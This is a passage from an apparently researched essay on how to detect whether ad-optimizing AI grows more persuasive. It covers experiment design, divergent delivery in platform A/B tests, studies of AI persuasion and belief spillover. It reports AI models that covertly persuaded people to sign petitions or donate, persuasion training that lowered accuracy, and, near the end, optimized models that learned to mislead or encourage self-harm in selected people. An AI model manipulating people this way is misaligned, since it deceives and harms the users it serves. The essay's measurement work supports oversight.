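The way to separate the two gains is to try every combination of old and new messages with old and new targeting. Say the mattress company and Meta run this experiment and get the following numbers of extra sales per 10,000 people reached:

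| | Old messages | New messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Old targeting** | 10 | 12 |
| **New targeting** | 15 | 21 |

The total improvement is 11 extra sales, and it splits into three parts:

- **Persuasion gain** = 12 − 10 = 2. The audience is the same and only the messages differ.
- **Targeting gain** = 15 − 10 = 5. The messages are the same and only the choice of audience differs.
- **Tailoring gain** = 21 − 10 − 2 − 5 = 4. This is the part that appears only when both change, for instance because the new software shows the new back-pain ad to people with bad backs and the new discount ad to bargain hunters.

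The experiment needs all four combinations. An advertiser who compared only the top left and bottom right cells would see sales per person double without knowing why. One who tested the messages only under the new targeting would conclude that the new messages were worth 6 extra sales, when 4 of those depend on that targeting.

Within each row, the software should choose the person first, and a random draw should then decide whether that person gets an old or a new message. Otherwise the two columns would contain different kinds of people. Meta would have to keep a frozen copy of its old delivery software to run the top row. The "old messages" should be fresh ads made by the old method. People tire of ads they have seen before, so last year's ads would probably lose to almost anything new, and the effect of novelty would be counted as persuasion.

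If 1% of people would buy a mattress without seeing an ad, detecting a persuasion gain of 2 purchases per 10,000 people would take about 4 million people for each kind of message. Measuring all three gains, with a held-out group for each kind of targeting, would take roughly 20 million. Most advertisers couldn't reach that many people, but Meta could pool many advertisers and repeat the experiment every year. The warning sign would be a persuasion gain that grew faster than the targeting gain.

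### Why ordinary A/B tests don't do this

Advertisers routinely compare messages using A/B tests, which Meta and Google both offer. These tests randomly split an audience in two and make one half eligible for ad A and the other half for ad B. The random split decides only which ad a person *could* see. The delivery algorithm then decides who sees it, and it picks different kinds of people for each ad, so the test is not equivalent to one row of the two-by-two. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) analyses this problem, known as divergent delivery.

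They show with a hypothetical example that it can make the worse ad win. The audience contains two kinds of people, Poets and Quants, and the advertiser is testing two ads, Words and Numbers. Words is better for everybody. Its effect is 12 on Poets, compared with 8 for Numbers, and 31 on Quants, compared with 29. But Numbers has relatively more appeal for Quants, so the algorithm shows Numbers to a group that is 74% Quants and Words to a group that is only 42% Quants. The average effects are then:

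- Words: 0.58 × 12 + 0.42 × 31 ≈ 20
- Numbers: 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 29 ≈ 24

The advertiser concludes that Numbers is the stronger ad, when in fact it was shown to people who were more likely to respond. The advertiser can't discover the mistake because the platform doesn't disclose which users are Poets and which are Quants.

Somebody looking for dangerous persuasion could make the same mistake. Suppose an AI system learned to write ads that the algorithm happened to show to more responsive people. In A/B tests, its ads would seem more persuasive every month, even if they were no better than the old ones for any particular person. An audience that was harder to sell to could also hide a real improvement in persuasion.

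Adding a held-out group for each ad doesn't solve the problem. Each ad's lift would be correct for the people the algorithm chose for that ad, but comparing the two lifts would still mean comparing different people. So holdout tests, which work well for measuring one campaign, can't show which of two messages is more persuasive.

Braun and Schwartz ran into this in 2018, when they tested recruitment ads for the City of Detroit with a held-out group for each ad. Over three weeks, Facebook showed 14 ads to 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for ads about a domestic violence officer but only 47.4% for ads about a patrol officer. The gap was wider between two public service announcements included for comparison. Women made up 57.0% of the audience for one about truancy and 50.8% for one about a police athletic league. These gaps aren't huge, but gender is one of the few traits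 that Facebook reports to advertisers, and its algorithm relies on many others.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, compared audiences on 86 characteristics. Fourteen were facts such as age and language, and 72 were numbers that Meta's ad software uses to summarize a user's behaviour. They counted how often the averages of two groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. This happened in 0.16% of comparisons between the test and control groups in 3,204 holdout tests, and in 22% of comparisons in 181,890 A/B tests.

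Some of those A/B tests compared campaigns with different budgets or target audiences, so differences were to be expected. But even when both ads had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding rules, 14.4% of comparisons exceeded the threshold in campaigns Meta optimized for conversions, compared with about 5% in awareness campaigns. This makes sense, because optimizing for conversions rewards selective delivery more than optimizing for awareness does.

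Four of the five authors worked for Meta, one of them part-time, and they describe divergent delivery as a deliberate feature. An advertiser usually wants to know how an ad will perform in practice, including whom the algorithm will show it to. Braun and Schwartz don't really dispute this. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) explains that they object to people presenting A/B results as if they came from balanced experiments.

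Burtch and colleagues also looked for settings that would make the audiences match. The advertiser has to tell Meta to reach as many people as possible, give every ad identical settings, choose the placement by hand, and show each person the ad about once. Only three tests in their sample came close enough to these settings, and all three had balanced audiences. They found 17 more in another two years of data, and one of them ran a new test with over 1.8 million impressions. Neither the 17 tests nor the new one showed clear evidence of imbalance, but they checked only a 1% sample of impressions for these later tests, which makes small imbalances harder to detect.

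A university could probably measure a persuasion gain from outside by running old and new ads with these settings, but the experiment would have three limits. Outsiders can check the balance only for age and gender. Meta's A/B tool counts only conversions it can attribute to an ad, which differ from the conversions the ad caused. The settings also turn off the search for likely buyers, which most commercial ads depend on, so the experiment could fill in something like the top row of the two-by-two but not the bottom row.

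### How much targeting is worth

The best evidence on targeting comes from an experiment that Meta had to run because it changed only how ads were delivered. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) studied 70,909 campaigns from more than 160 countries during one week in the fall of 2021. All of them aimed to make sales, mostly on the advertisers' own websites. The advertisers had installed Meta's tracking code, which sends purchase records to the software that picks ads.

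The experiment measured the value of these purchase records. For each campaign, Meta set aside two random slices, each with 5% of the audience and 5% of the budget. In one slice, the software targeted likely buyers, as usual. In the other, it targeted people likely to click on the ad, since Meta can observe clicks without the advertiser's help. Both slices used the same ads, and Meta withheld them from a tenth of the people in each, so the experiment could measure purchases caused by the ads rather than clicks or all purchases by people who saw them.

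When the software used purchase records to look for buyers, the median cost of winning an extra customer was $38.16. Under the median loss of effectiveness from looking for clicks instead, that cost would rise 31%, to $49.93. About 90% of campaigns did worse when the software looked for clicks, and small advertisers lost much more than large ones.

Since the messages didn't change, this gain came from targeting. It is larger than the 25% rise in return per ad dollar that Meta has reported since 2022. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts customers and the other counts revenue, but better targeting could plausibly explain Meta's whole rise even if no ad became more persuasive.

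The result also shows that targeting can find more people who will buy because of an ad, not only people like Anna, who already had the mattress in her basket. If the software had only found more people like her, the held-out people would have bought just as much and the number of extra customers wouldn't have gone up.

The click-seeking software in the experiment could still use data that Meta gets from other companies to predict who would click, so losing all of those data would probably cost advertisers more than 31%. But the researchers had to use a simpler click model than Meta's real one, and in a separate test the simpler model made purchases 10% more expensive, so the experiment exaggerates the loss a little. The results are also per dollar, not per person, so they can't go straight into the two-by-two. Two of the four authors worked at Meta when they did the research.

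Six months later, the ads aimed at likely buyers had also produced substantially more long-term customers per dollar. Better targeting may have matched people with products they liked. But Wernerfelt and his co-authors point out that companies may have kept advertising to the people who had bought, or that buying something once may make people more likely to buy it again whether or not it suited them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is only weak evidence that the targeting was good for customers.

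### What AI-made messages have achieved

The evidence on messages is much weaker, mainly because most studies don't measure purchases. A finding that AI makes "better ads" could mean that people prefer the ads, click on them more or buy more because of them.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven randomized experiments that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Each experiment replaced some part of the business with a version that used generative AI. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales the most, by 16.3%. Better handling of search queries and AI-written product descriptions each raised sales by around 2–3%.

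The two experiments closest to advertising used AI to write push messages and Google ad titles. Fang and colleagues describe the effect on sales in their advertising experiments as undetectable. But they also count four of the five experiments with detailed sales data as positive, so at least one of the two advertising experiments must have shown some gain, presumably a small one.

Customers in the control group had nobody to ask, so the 16.3% increase is not a persuasion gain in the sense of the two-by-two. A chatbot that tells someone whether a phone charger fits a European socket can increase sales a lot without being persuasive. The search experiment improved the match between people and products, so it is closer to targeting. Fang and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of better information from that of more appealing content.

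Other results bear on whether the extra sales were good for customers. The AI tools made more people buy but didn't make buyers spend more per order. Returns didn't go up and ratings didn't go down, which is only some evidence against the AI tricking people, because they may not bother to return a cheap item from abroad. The gains were largest for newer, less active and lower-spending customers, who most need help finding things but may also be the easiest to manipulate. Two of the authors consulted for the platform during the project and another was its employee.

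Taboola, a company that places ads on other companies' websites, gave its advertisers an AI image generator in July 2023. *AI in disguise*, by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, compared 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers who had run both human-made and AI-made images under otherwise similar conditions. The AI images got about as many clicks as the human-made ones, and more if viewers didn't think they looked like AI.

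This was a quasi-experiment that used comparisons advertisers had already set up, so differences in who saw each image may explain some of the results. Clicks are also a poor guide to persuasion. One pair of ads in the study had the headline "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!", and many people might click on that without buying a gazebo.

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran ads written by large language models on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaMA 3.1 wrote ads for newspaper articles, aimed at men, women, young adults or older adults. Some ads adopted the group's way of talking, some brought in themes the group was supposed to care about, and some emphasized the parts of the article most likely to appeal to it. The researchers then tested the best ads for one travel article against a general-interest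 ad and an image with no text, measuring engagement by likes, shares, comments and saves.

The personalized ads did no better overall. Ads that imitated how older people talk did worse, engaging 14% of older adults compared with 19% for the general ad. This suggests that clumsy tailoring can reduce engagement.

But each ad reached only about 500 to 800 people, and roughly 20% of them engaged. A test of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 percentage points, so personalization could have made the ads a quarter more engaging without the test detecting it. The researchers also used Meta's A/B tool, and they acknowledge that divergent delivery prevents them from attributing the results to the message alone.

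*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) measured people's stated preferences. In its first study, 400 people judged one-line ads for an imaginary phone, written by humans or by GPT-3.5 to suit people who were either open to new experiences or prone to anxiety. Participants chose the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. But open people rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the AI ad written for them, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. Ads written for anxious people showed no such advantage.

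The second study dropped personalization and used much newer models, including GPT-5. Its 800 participants saw pairs of complete ads, one made by humans and one by AI. They preferred the AI ad 59.1% of the time. The advantage was largest when the ads appealed to expert authority (63.0%) or to the popularity of the product (62.5%). The advantage disappeared for ads that relied on scarcity, such as a limited-time offer.

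The scarcity result offers little reassurance about false urgency, one of the most common manipulative tricks, because people's preferences are a bad way to measure manipulation. A countdown clock can annoy someone and still get them to buy. El Fraihi and colleagues ran a survey alongside their live ads and found that men, women and young adults all preferred the general-interest ad, though it had no advantage when it ran on Meta. Preference studies are therefore better evidence that AI can write attractive ads than that it can write effective ones.

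The largest relevant study tested political rather than commercial persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people talked with 19 language models about political issues and reported their opinions. The researchers chose which model each person talked to, so the study avoided divergent delivery. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalization added little. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

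In terms of the two-by-two, this study found a large persuasion gain and a small tailoring gain, though it measured stated opinions, not purchases. It shows that a message can become much more persuasive without any information about the person receiving it. If ad platforms trained their generative tools on sales the way Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on persuasion, the first big gains could come from messages that work better on everybody.

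Other research finds more benefit from personalization. Meguellati and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, given demographic facts about its opponents, out-argued humans in about two thirds of debates, and another in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles beat unmatched ones. They also cite two studies in which personalization improved only modestly on a good general message. On balance, the evidence shows that tailoring by language models sometimes helps a little, and that writing a better message for everyone usually helps more.

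None of these studies tested all four combinations of messages and targeting. Targeting changed the cost of acquiring a customer by 31%, while AI-written ads had little or no detectable effect on purchases. This suggests that targeting affected purchases much more than AI-written ads did when these experiments ran. But the shopping experiments ended in mid-2024, and writing models have improved a great deal since, so somebody should repeat the experiments.

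### Does tailoring make the distinction meaningless?

A good objection to this approach is that some ads can't be separated from their audience. If software writes an ad for Ben using what it knows about him, it makes no sense to ask how much of the effect comes from the message and how much from choosing whom to show it to.

Current ad systems already make it harder to separate better messages from better targeting, because they match each advertiser's many ads to different people, and the text of an ad also affects who sees it. El Fraihi and colleagues ran ads with no targeting instructions and let Meta choose the audience. An image with no text went to an audience that was 62.7% men. Adding text in a style meant for women cut that to 54.4%. Text that emphasized what young adults might like about the article raised their share from 40.9% to 49.1%. Text in a style meant for older adults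 instead cut their share from 14.1% to 8.1%.

Writing an ad is also a form of targeting. An optimizer that could change only the ad's words could still raise sales by attracting people who are more likely to buy.

This is a serious problem for ordinary A/B tests, but an experiment can still separate better messages from better targeting by holding the audience fixed. Researchers can draw a random sample of the old audience and divide it into three groups. Each person in the first group gets the ad that the old system would have picked for them. Each person in the second gets the ad that the new system picks or writes for them. Each person in the third gets an ad that the new system made for someone else in the sample, chosen at random.

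Suppose the three groups make 10, 16 and 12 extra purchases per 10,000 people. The new system's ads raise the figure from 10 to 12 even when they go to the wrong people, so the persuasion gain is 2. Sending them to the right people raises it to 16, so the tailoring gain is 4. The experiment only needs a way to swap ads between people, and doesn't require defining "the message" separately from the person it was for.

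Shuffling tailored ads among people could make tailoring look more valuable than it is, because an ad that mentions a bad back might do worse than a bland one with someone whose back is fine. Comparing the tailored ads with the single best ad for everyone would be fairer. For either test, the platform has to bypass its own delivery algorithm for the people involved, so outsiders can't run it alone.

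The objection is right, though, that a tailoring gain is hard to interpret. If a person with back pain sees a truthful ad about mattresses for back pain, tailoring has given them a useful reason to buy one. The frightening ad that Ben saw at 3 a.m. was also tailored, but it exploited a weakness. Both ads could raise the tailoring gain by the same amount. A growing gain is therefore a reason to read the ads and check who is getting them, but it isn't evidence of manipulation on its own.

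The comparison between messages and targeting is meant to detect a general skill at persuasion, so it also makes sense to leave out the tailoring gain. A system that sells well only because it knows what people have bought may not have that skill.

So far, tailoring looks like the smallest of the three gains, but the experiments have tested only simple forms of it. El Fraihi and colleagues tailored ads to age or gender, and Meguellati and colleagues to a single personality trait. Meta's delivery software uses 72 numbers per person, which draw on information such as the pages someone has liked and how often they click on ads. A model that wrote ads from that kind of information could gain much more from tailoring than any of these studies found.

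## Follow-up studies of whether effects last and reach beliefs

The experiments described so far mostly measure what people do within a few weeks of seeing an ad. If Ben buys a mattress in May, researchers can't tell from the purchase whether the ad still influences him in November, or whether he now believes his old mattress was damaging his heart. To find out, they have to go back to the same people later and ask about their wider beliefs as well as the product.

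Studies need to measure persistence and spillover into other beliefs separately, because an effect can have one without the other. Loyalty to a mattress brand can last for years without changing what people think about anything else. A scare about sleep and heart disease can change what people believe about their health and be forgotten in a week.

### How fast persuasion fades

The simplest model of fading is the one physicists use for radioactive decay:

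effect after time t = initial effect × ½^(t ÷ half-life)

The half-life is the time it takes for half of the effect to disappear. Two measurements are enough to estimate it:

half-life = t × 0.693 ÷ ln(initial effect ÷ effect after time t)

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems chatted with people by text about British policy questions, typically for about 14 minutes. Right afterwards, they agreed with the AI's side 12.9 points more, on a 100-point scale, than people who had chatted about something neutral. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, 1.9 points of the effect remained. The formula therefore gives a half-life of 10 × 0.693 ÷ ln(12.9 ÷ 1.9), or about 3.6 months. The margin of error on the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the half-life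 could be anything from two to five months.

A single half-life doesn't describe how the effect fades, though. If the effect halved every 3.6 months, about 82% would remain after one month, but the 2025 study of political persuasion by chatbots found only 36–42% remaining. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people through five surveys. One week after a single political message, 32% of the effect remained, which implies a half-life of about four days. At that rate, only about 0.01% would remain after eight weeks, but 6–8% of people were still persuaded. Most of the effect seems to fade quickly while a small part lasts much longer, so a useful study needs at least one early follow-up and one late one.

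Other studies of political persuasion also find that most of the effect fades quickly. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarizes research for reporters, describes a study of television ads in the 2000 US presidential election. About half of the ads' remaining effect on Election Day came from those aired in the final week, and the other half from those aired in the five weeks before. If the campaigns had advertised equally in all six weeks, that would mean a half-life of about a week. They probably bought more ads near the end, which would make the half-life longer.

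*Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pooled 77 attempts to reduce hostility between American partisans and found an average shift of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, but the shift faded within two weeks. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy. They felt warmer toward Republicans, but most of the effect was gone a week later.

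One exception is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), in which a chatbot argued people into stricter or more lenient moral judgements. Among those it pushed toward strictness, the average rating of how immoral an act was rose from 3.2 to 4.4 right after the chat and was 4.7 two weeks later. The study was small and two weeks is a short time, but the result suggests that the effects of persuasion don't always fade.

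### Why a short half-life isn't very reassuring

Ben won't see just one mattress ad. If each ad adds the same amount of influence and the influence decays with a fixed half-life, the total levels off at:

standing effect = effect of one ad ÷ (1 − share that remains when the next ad arrives)

If a person sees one ad a day and each ad's effect has a half-life of a week, about 91% of the accumulated effect remains when the next ad arrives, and the total levels off at about 11 times the effect of a single ad. With a half-life of two weeks, it levels off at about 21 times. An optimizer that made the effects last twice as long would therefore increase the total nearly as much as one that made each ad's effect twice as strong.

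In real people, repeated messages probably don't add up to a larger effect, though they seem to make the effect last longer. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, three messages persuaded people no more than one did, but after a week, 83% of the effect of three messages remained, compared with 32% for one. That advantage had disappeared after eight weeks. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) similarly found that simple reminders made factual corrections last significantly longer. Ad platforms can send as many reminders as an advertiser will pay for.

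Some effects of ads grow over time. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of long-running industry experiments, describes a test in which the music service Pandora varied how many ads its listeners heard. Effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. Google has also reported effects that were still increasing after many weeks. These tests measured how users react to the number of ads, not how persuasive the ads are, but they show that a typical 30-day test can end long before people have finished reacting.

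There is little evidence on whether ads have lasting effects on sales. *How Search Engine Advertising Affects Sales over Time* (2020) estimated that about 70% of an online seller's sales in one period carried over into the next, whereas an earlier study of a clothing retailer had put the carryover of search ads at almost zero. The 2020 study wasn't an experiment, and a shop with loyal customers would sell steadily even if its ads had no lasting effect, so 70% is probably too high. Ads can also change when people buy. An ad might get Ben to buy a mattress in May that he would have bought in July, and a holdout test that ends in May would count this as an extra sale. The finding that ads aimed at likely buyers had produced more long-term customers six months later suggests that not all sales from ads are purchases made early.

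A warning sign would be a year-to-year rise in the share of an ad's effect that remains after a fixed time. Researchers would have to compare the same kind of ad, outcome and number of repetitions. A single long half-life isn't a warning sign, since people have always remembered some ads for decades.

### What 819 vaccine-ad experiments found about beliefs

The largest body of evidence on whether social media ads change beliefs comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 819 randomized experiments that 174 public health organizations ran on Facebook and Instagram between December 2020 and November 2021. The ads cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. In each experiment, Meta withheld the ads from a random group and then surveyed people in both groups. The sample includes nearly every such experiment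 on vaccines from that period, so it avoids the usual bias from researchers publishing only their successes.

On average, the ads raised the share of people who gave the answer the organizations hoped for by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. Applied to 2.1 billion people, that is about 11.6 million people influenced, at $3.41 each. The average hides large differences between questions:

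| What the survey asked about | Change in favourable answers (percentage points) | Cost per person influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Where to get a vaccine | 1.23 | $0.77 |
| Whether people they respect would approve | 0.81 | $1.00 |
| Whether vaccines are safe | 0.62 | $3.20 |
| Whether vaccines work | 0.45 (not reliable) | $2.43 |
| Whether vaccination is important | 0.43 | $2.41 |
| Whether the advertiser is trustworthy | 0.12 (not reliable) | $11.79 |
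| Whether they would get vaccinated | 0.10 (not reliable) | $17.14 |

The ads were most effective at teaching people where to get vaccinated. They also changed some beliefs, such as whether vaccines are safe, but Athey and colleagues couldn't detect any average effect on willingness to get vaccinated. Their estimate of $5.68 per extra vaccination relies on a correlation between survey answers and vaccination rates across US counties, and they acknowledge that it wouldn't hold if the ads' effects were very short-lived.

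Beliefs about vaccines seem much harder to change than interest in a product. The paper cites an analysis of 2,892 brand-advertising experiments in which ads raised people's stated intention to buy by about 10% relative to baseline. The vaccine ads raised favourable answers by about 1%.

A typical experiment collected 1,861 answers, enough to detect a change of about 6 percentage points, which is more than ten times the average effect. Only 99 of the 819 experiments had statistically significant results at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce about 82. Detecting the average effect required pooling 1.5 million answers from hundreds of campaigns. One author worked for Meta and owned its stock. Meta also paid for another author's work and had funded other research by a third.

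These organizations paid to change beliefs about vaccines, so a change in those beliefs isn't spillover, but the result is a useful benchmark. If ads designed to change a belief shift it by half a percentage point, ads that shift it by accident will probably do so by much less. If the spillover from ordinary ads were a tenth as large, the same method would need roughly 18 million survey answers to detect it.

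### Do ads that sell things also change other beliefs?

Commercial persuasion could change beliefs as well as purchases, because some beliefs make people more likely to buy. A company that sells vitamin supplements might get more orders from people who distrust their doctors. A trading app gains customers when people believe that ordinary people get rich by trading every day, and a seller of emergency food gains customers when people expect society to collapse. These advertisers don't pay for changes in beliefs, but an optimizer rewarded for their sales still has an incentive to produce them.

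No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether the effects of optimized commercial persuasion last and reach beliefs. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, comes close. For six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of a random subset of 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram volunteers. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, hostility between the parties, turnout, opinions of Donald Trump or any other main outcome. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on knowledge and polarization. The academics controlled the paper's text, and Meta couldn't block publication.

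The small effect of political ads on political beliefs makes a large effect from commercial ads seem unlikely, but the experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Most importantly, Meta replaced the political ads with non-political ones, so everyone in the experiment kept seeing commercial ads, and the study can't measure how those ads affected anyone's beliefs. Campaigns also showed their ads mainly to their own supporters, and the most common goal of the presidential ads was to raise money, not to change minds. The election was one of the most heavily covered in history, so ads had little to add.

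The donation results show that a study can easily miss a commercially important effect. An earlier manuscript of the same study found no significant effect on campaign contributions, but its margin of error included effects of up to $2.50 per person in the official records, which would have been enough to justify the campaigns' spending.

### Getting people to act without changing their minds

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that sales can stand in for belief surveys. Ads that aren't selling much better may still be changing beliefs considerably.

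Researchers ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants texted for about seven minutes with an AI model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The model tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a topic such as nuclear disarmament or pig farming, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject. Participants could then sign on a separate website with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who finished signing.

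The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also changed attitudes. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

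Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look because the experiments compared so few conditions. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. All eight strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation to explain.

Two other results make a stronger case. Instructing the AI to give people facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine every technique. The attitude changes were also mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters who hadn't got round to acting.

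Commercial persuasion could also easily change behavior without changing beliefs. An optimizer can increase sales by nudging people who already half want the product, so rising sales don't necessarily mean it is gaining power over beliefs. People may also be at risk even if their attitudes stay the same. For example, an ad can get a compulsive gambler to open a casino's app tonight even if he remains quite sure that gambling is ruining his life.

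In a paper that first appeared in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how well AI and professional canvassers persuade people to donate real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and paid them £140 an hour. After a text conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

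The test favoured the AI because it can write long messages instantly, and giving away a £1 bonus is an easy decision. When the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they couldn't detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on how much people gave. This is somewhat reassuring about lasting control over what people do, but much less so when the first decision is expensive, because a gambler doesn't get the lost money back when the influence fades.

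### Facebook's ad-free group

Meta already has most of what a spillover test needs. Since 2013 it has kept ads out of the news feeds of a random 0.5% of Facebook users, about 14.5 million people according to Kellogg Insight. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) explains that software assigns each new user to the ad-free group or not based on their randomly generated user ID, and that they stay there for as long as they use Facebook. Meta keeps the ad-free group so that it can tell whether ads are driving users away.

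The researchers surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries in the spring of 2022, about a third of them from the ad-free group. The two groups valued Facebook almost equally, at a median of $31.95 a month without ads and $31.04 with them. Ads reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 9.4%. Four of the seven authors were Meta employees, and a fifth had been one during the research.

Nobody has published a comparison of what the two groups believe. The 2022 survey ended with extra questions for other Meta research projects, so adding questions about beliefs would be easy. A survey of the same size could detect a difference of about 1.3 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly. Detecting a difference of 0.55 points, the average effect of the vaccine ads, would take about 290,000 people, including about 97,000 from the ad-free group. About 3% of the ad-free users who saw the 2022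 invitation completed the survey, so Meta would have to show it to roughly 3 million ad-free users.

The comparison would have some flaws. Ad-free users spend more time on Facebook and see more posts from friends and news pages, so a gap in beliefs might come from those posts instead of the ads. They also see no political ads in their feeds, and a change in beliefs that a political campaign paid for isn't spillover. Meta could deal with this by creating another random group that sees commercial ads but no political ones. Ad-free users still see ads on television and other websites, which would make the gap smaller than the full effect of advertising.

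### A spillover test

The questions have to come first. Meta, or preferably an outside team, would publish a list of beliefs before looking at any answers, along with the direction in which it expects ads to push each one. Most of the questions should have a correct answer, because a bare difference in beliefs could mean that ads had taught people something true. For example:

| Subject | Question | Ads that might change the answer |
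|---|---|---|
| Health | Do most healthy adults need vitamin supplements? | Supplements |
| Money | Do most people who trade shares every day make a profit? | Trading apps |
| Politics | Is violent crime higher than it was 30 years ago? | Home alarms |
| Control: should not differ | Is the Pacific larger than the Atlantic? | None |
| Control: should differ | Have you heard of this brand? (one sold mainly through Facebook ads) | That brand's |

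The control questions check whether the survey works. In the 2022 survey, 3.1% of the ad-free users who saw the invitation completed it, compared with 2.4% of the others, so the two groups of respondents may differ in ways unrelated to ads. If they gave different answers about the Pacific, the researchers would know that the groups weren't comparable. If they were equally likely to have heard of the brand, the survey would be too weak to detect subtler effects.

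Fixing the list of outcomes in advance matters because a survey that measures many of them is likely to produce some significant results by chance. Allcott and colleagues had nine main outcomes and three experimental groups, and two of their results looked significant when considered alone. One seemed to show that removing a subset of political ads had helped Trump. Neither was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, and because they had published their plan beforehand, they couldn't quietly build the paper around those two.

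The ad-free group can show how far beliefs have diverged over many years, but not how fast they change. For that, Meta would need a new experiment. It could survey a few hundred thousand users who see ads, remove the ads for a random half, and survey everyone again after one month, six months and a year. If the two groups' answers diverged, the speed of the divergence would show how long the influence of past ads lasts. To check whether the ad system was getting more powerful, Meta would repeat the experiment every two years or so with the same questions.

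Follow-up studies should keep surveying the comparison group as well as the group exposed to persuasion. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalysed an experiment on chatbots and mistaken beliefs, in which the gap between people who had talked with a misleading AI and people who had talked with a neutral one shrank over time. About 62% of the shrinkage came from changes in the neutral group, so a researcher who assumed that group had not changed would have misread the result. Under some assumptions about the people who dropped out, that share falls to 39%.

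Some recent studies need fewer participants because they use a persistence coefficient, which estimates how much of each person's immediate change remains at the follow-up, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) uses it because it has much more statistical power than comparing the groups again at the end. However, anything else that changes people's answers between the "before" and "after" surveys, and keeps affecting them, looks like a lasting effect. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) argues that this is unlikely when the two surveys are minutes apart. In an ad experiment they would be a month apart, and the news during that month could also change people's answers, so directly comparing the randomized groups is safer.

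Advertisers could also run a cheaper version with the Meta survey tools that produced the vaccine data. A trading app's campaign could include one question about whether day traders make money, and Meta could pool the answers from hundreds of campaigns for the same kind of product.

### Hasn't advertising always shaped beliefs?

Advertising has long affected more than what people buy, and people have long complained about it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who argued in 1958 that advertising makes people want things they don't need. Mouthwash ads have made generations of people anxious about their breath. A sceptic could reasonably say that a spillover test would find some effect, that the effect would already be well known, and that nobody would know what to do about it.

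Unlike a copywriter, an ad optimizer might spread a belief that nobody chose to promote. A copywriter who sells mouthwash by making people anxious does so deliberately, and the whole country sees the same ad, so a dentist can write to the newspaper about it. If certain parents buy more water filters after seeing ads that hint that tap water harms children, an optimizer would show them more of those ads, and perhaps generate new ones, without anyone at the filter company or Meta having decided to frighten parents. Other people would see different ads for the same filter, so few of those who could correct the claim would see it.

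The test also takes the gap between the two groups in the first survey as its baseline, so the existing effects of ordinary advertising don't count as a warning. If the gap stayed the same through several rounds of better optimization, the sceptic would be right. If it widened on the questions where ads push people toward wrong answers, but not on the control questions, advertising would be changing beliefs more than it used to.

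## Training experiments in which optimized models learn to manipulate particular people

Training experiments have produced models that behave much like the hypothetical water-filter campaign, which frightens certain parents without anyone having decided that it should. Researchers rewarded the models only for getting a good response, and the models learned to mislead people or encourage them to harm themselves. Sometimes they did this only to the people on whom it worked. Most of these experiments used simulated people, which limits what they can show about real customers.

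### How optimization finds a weakness

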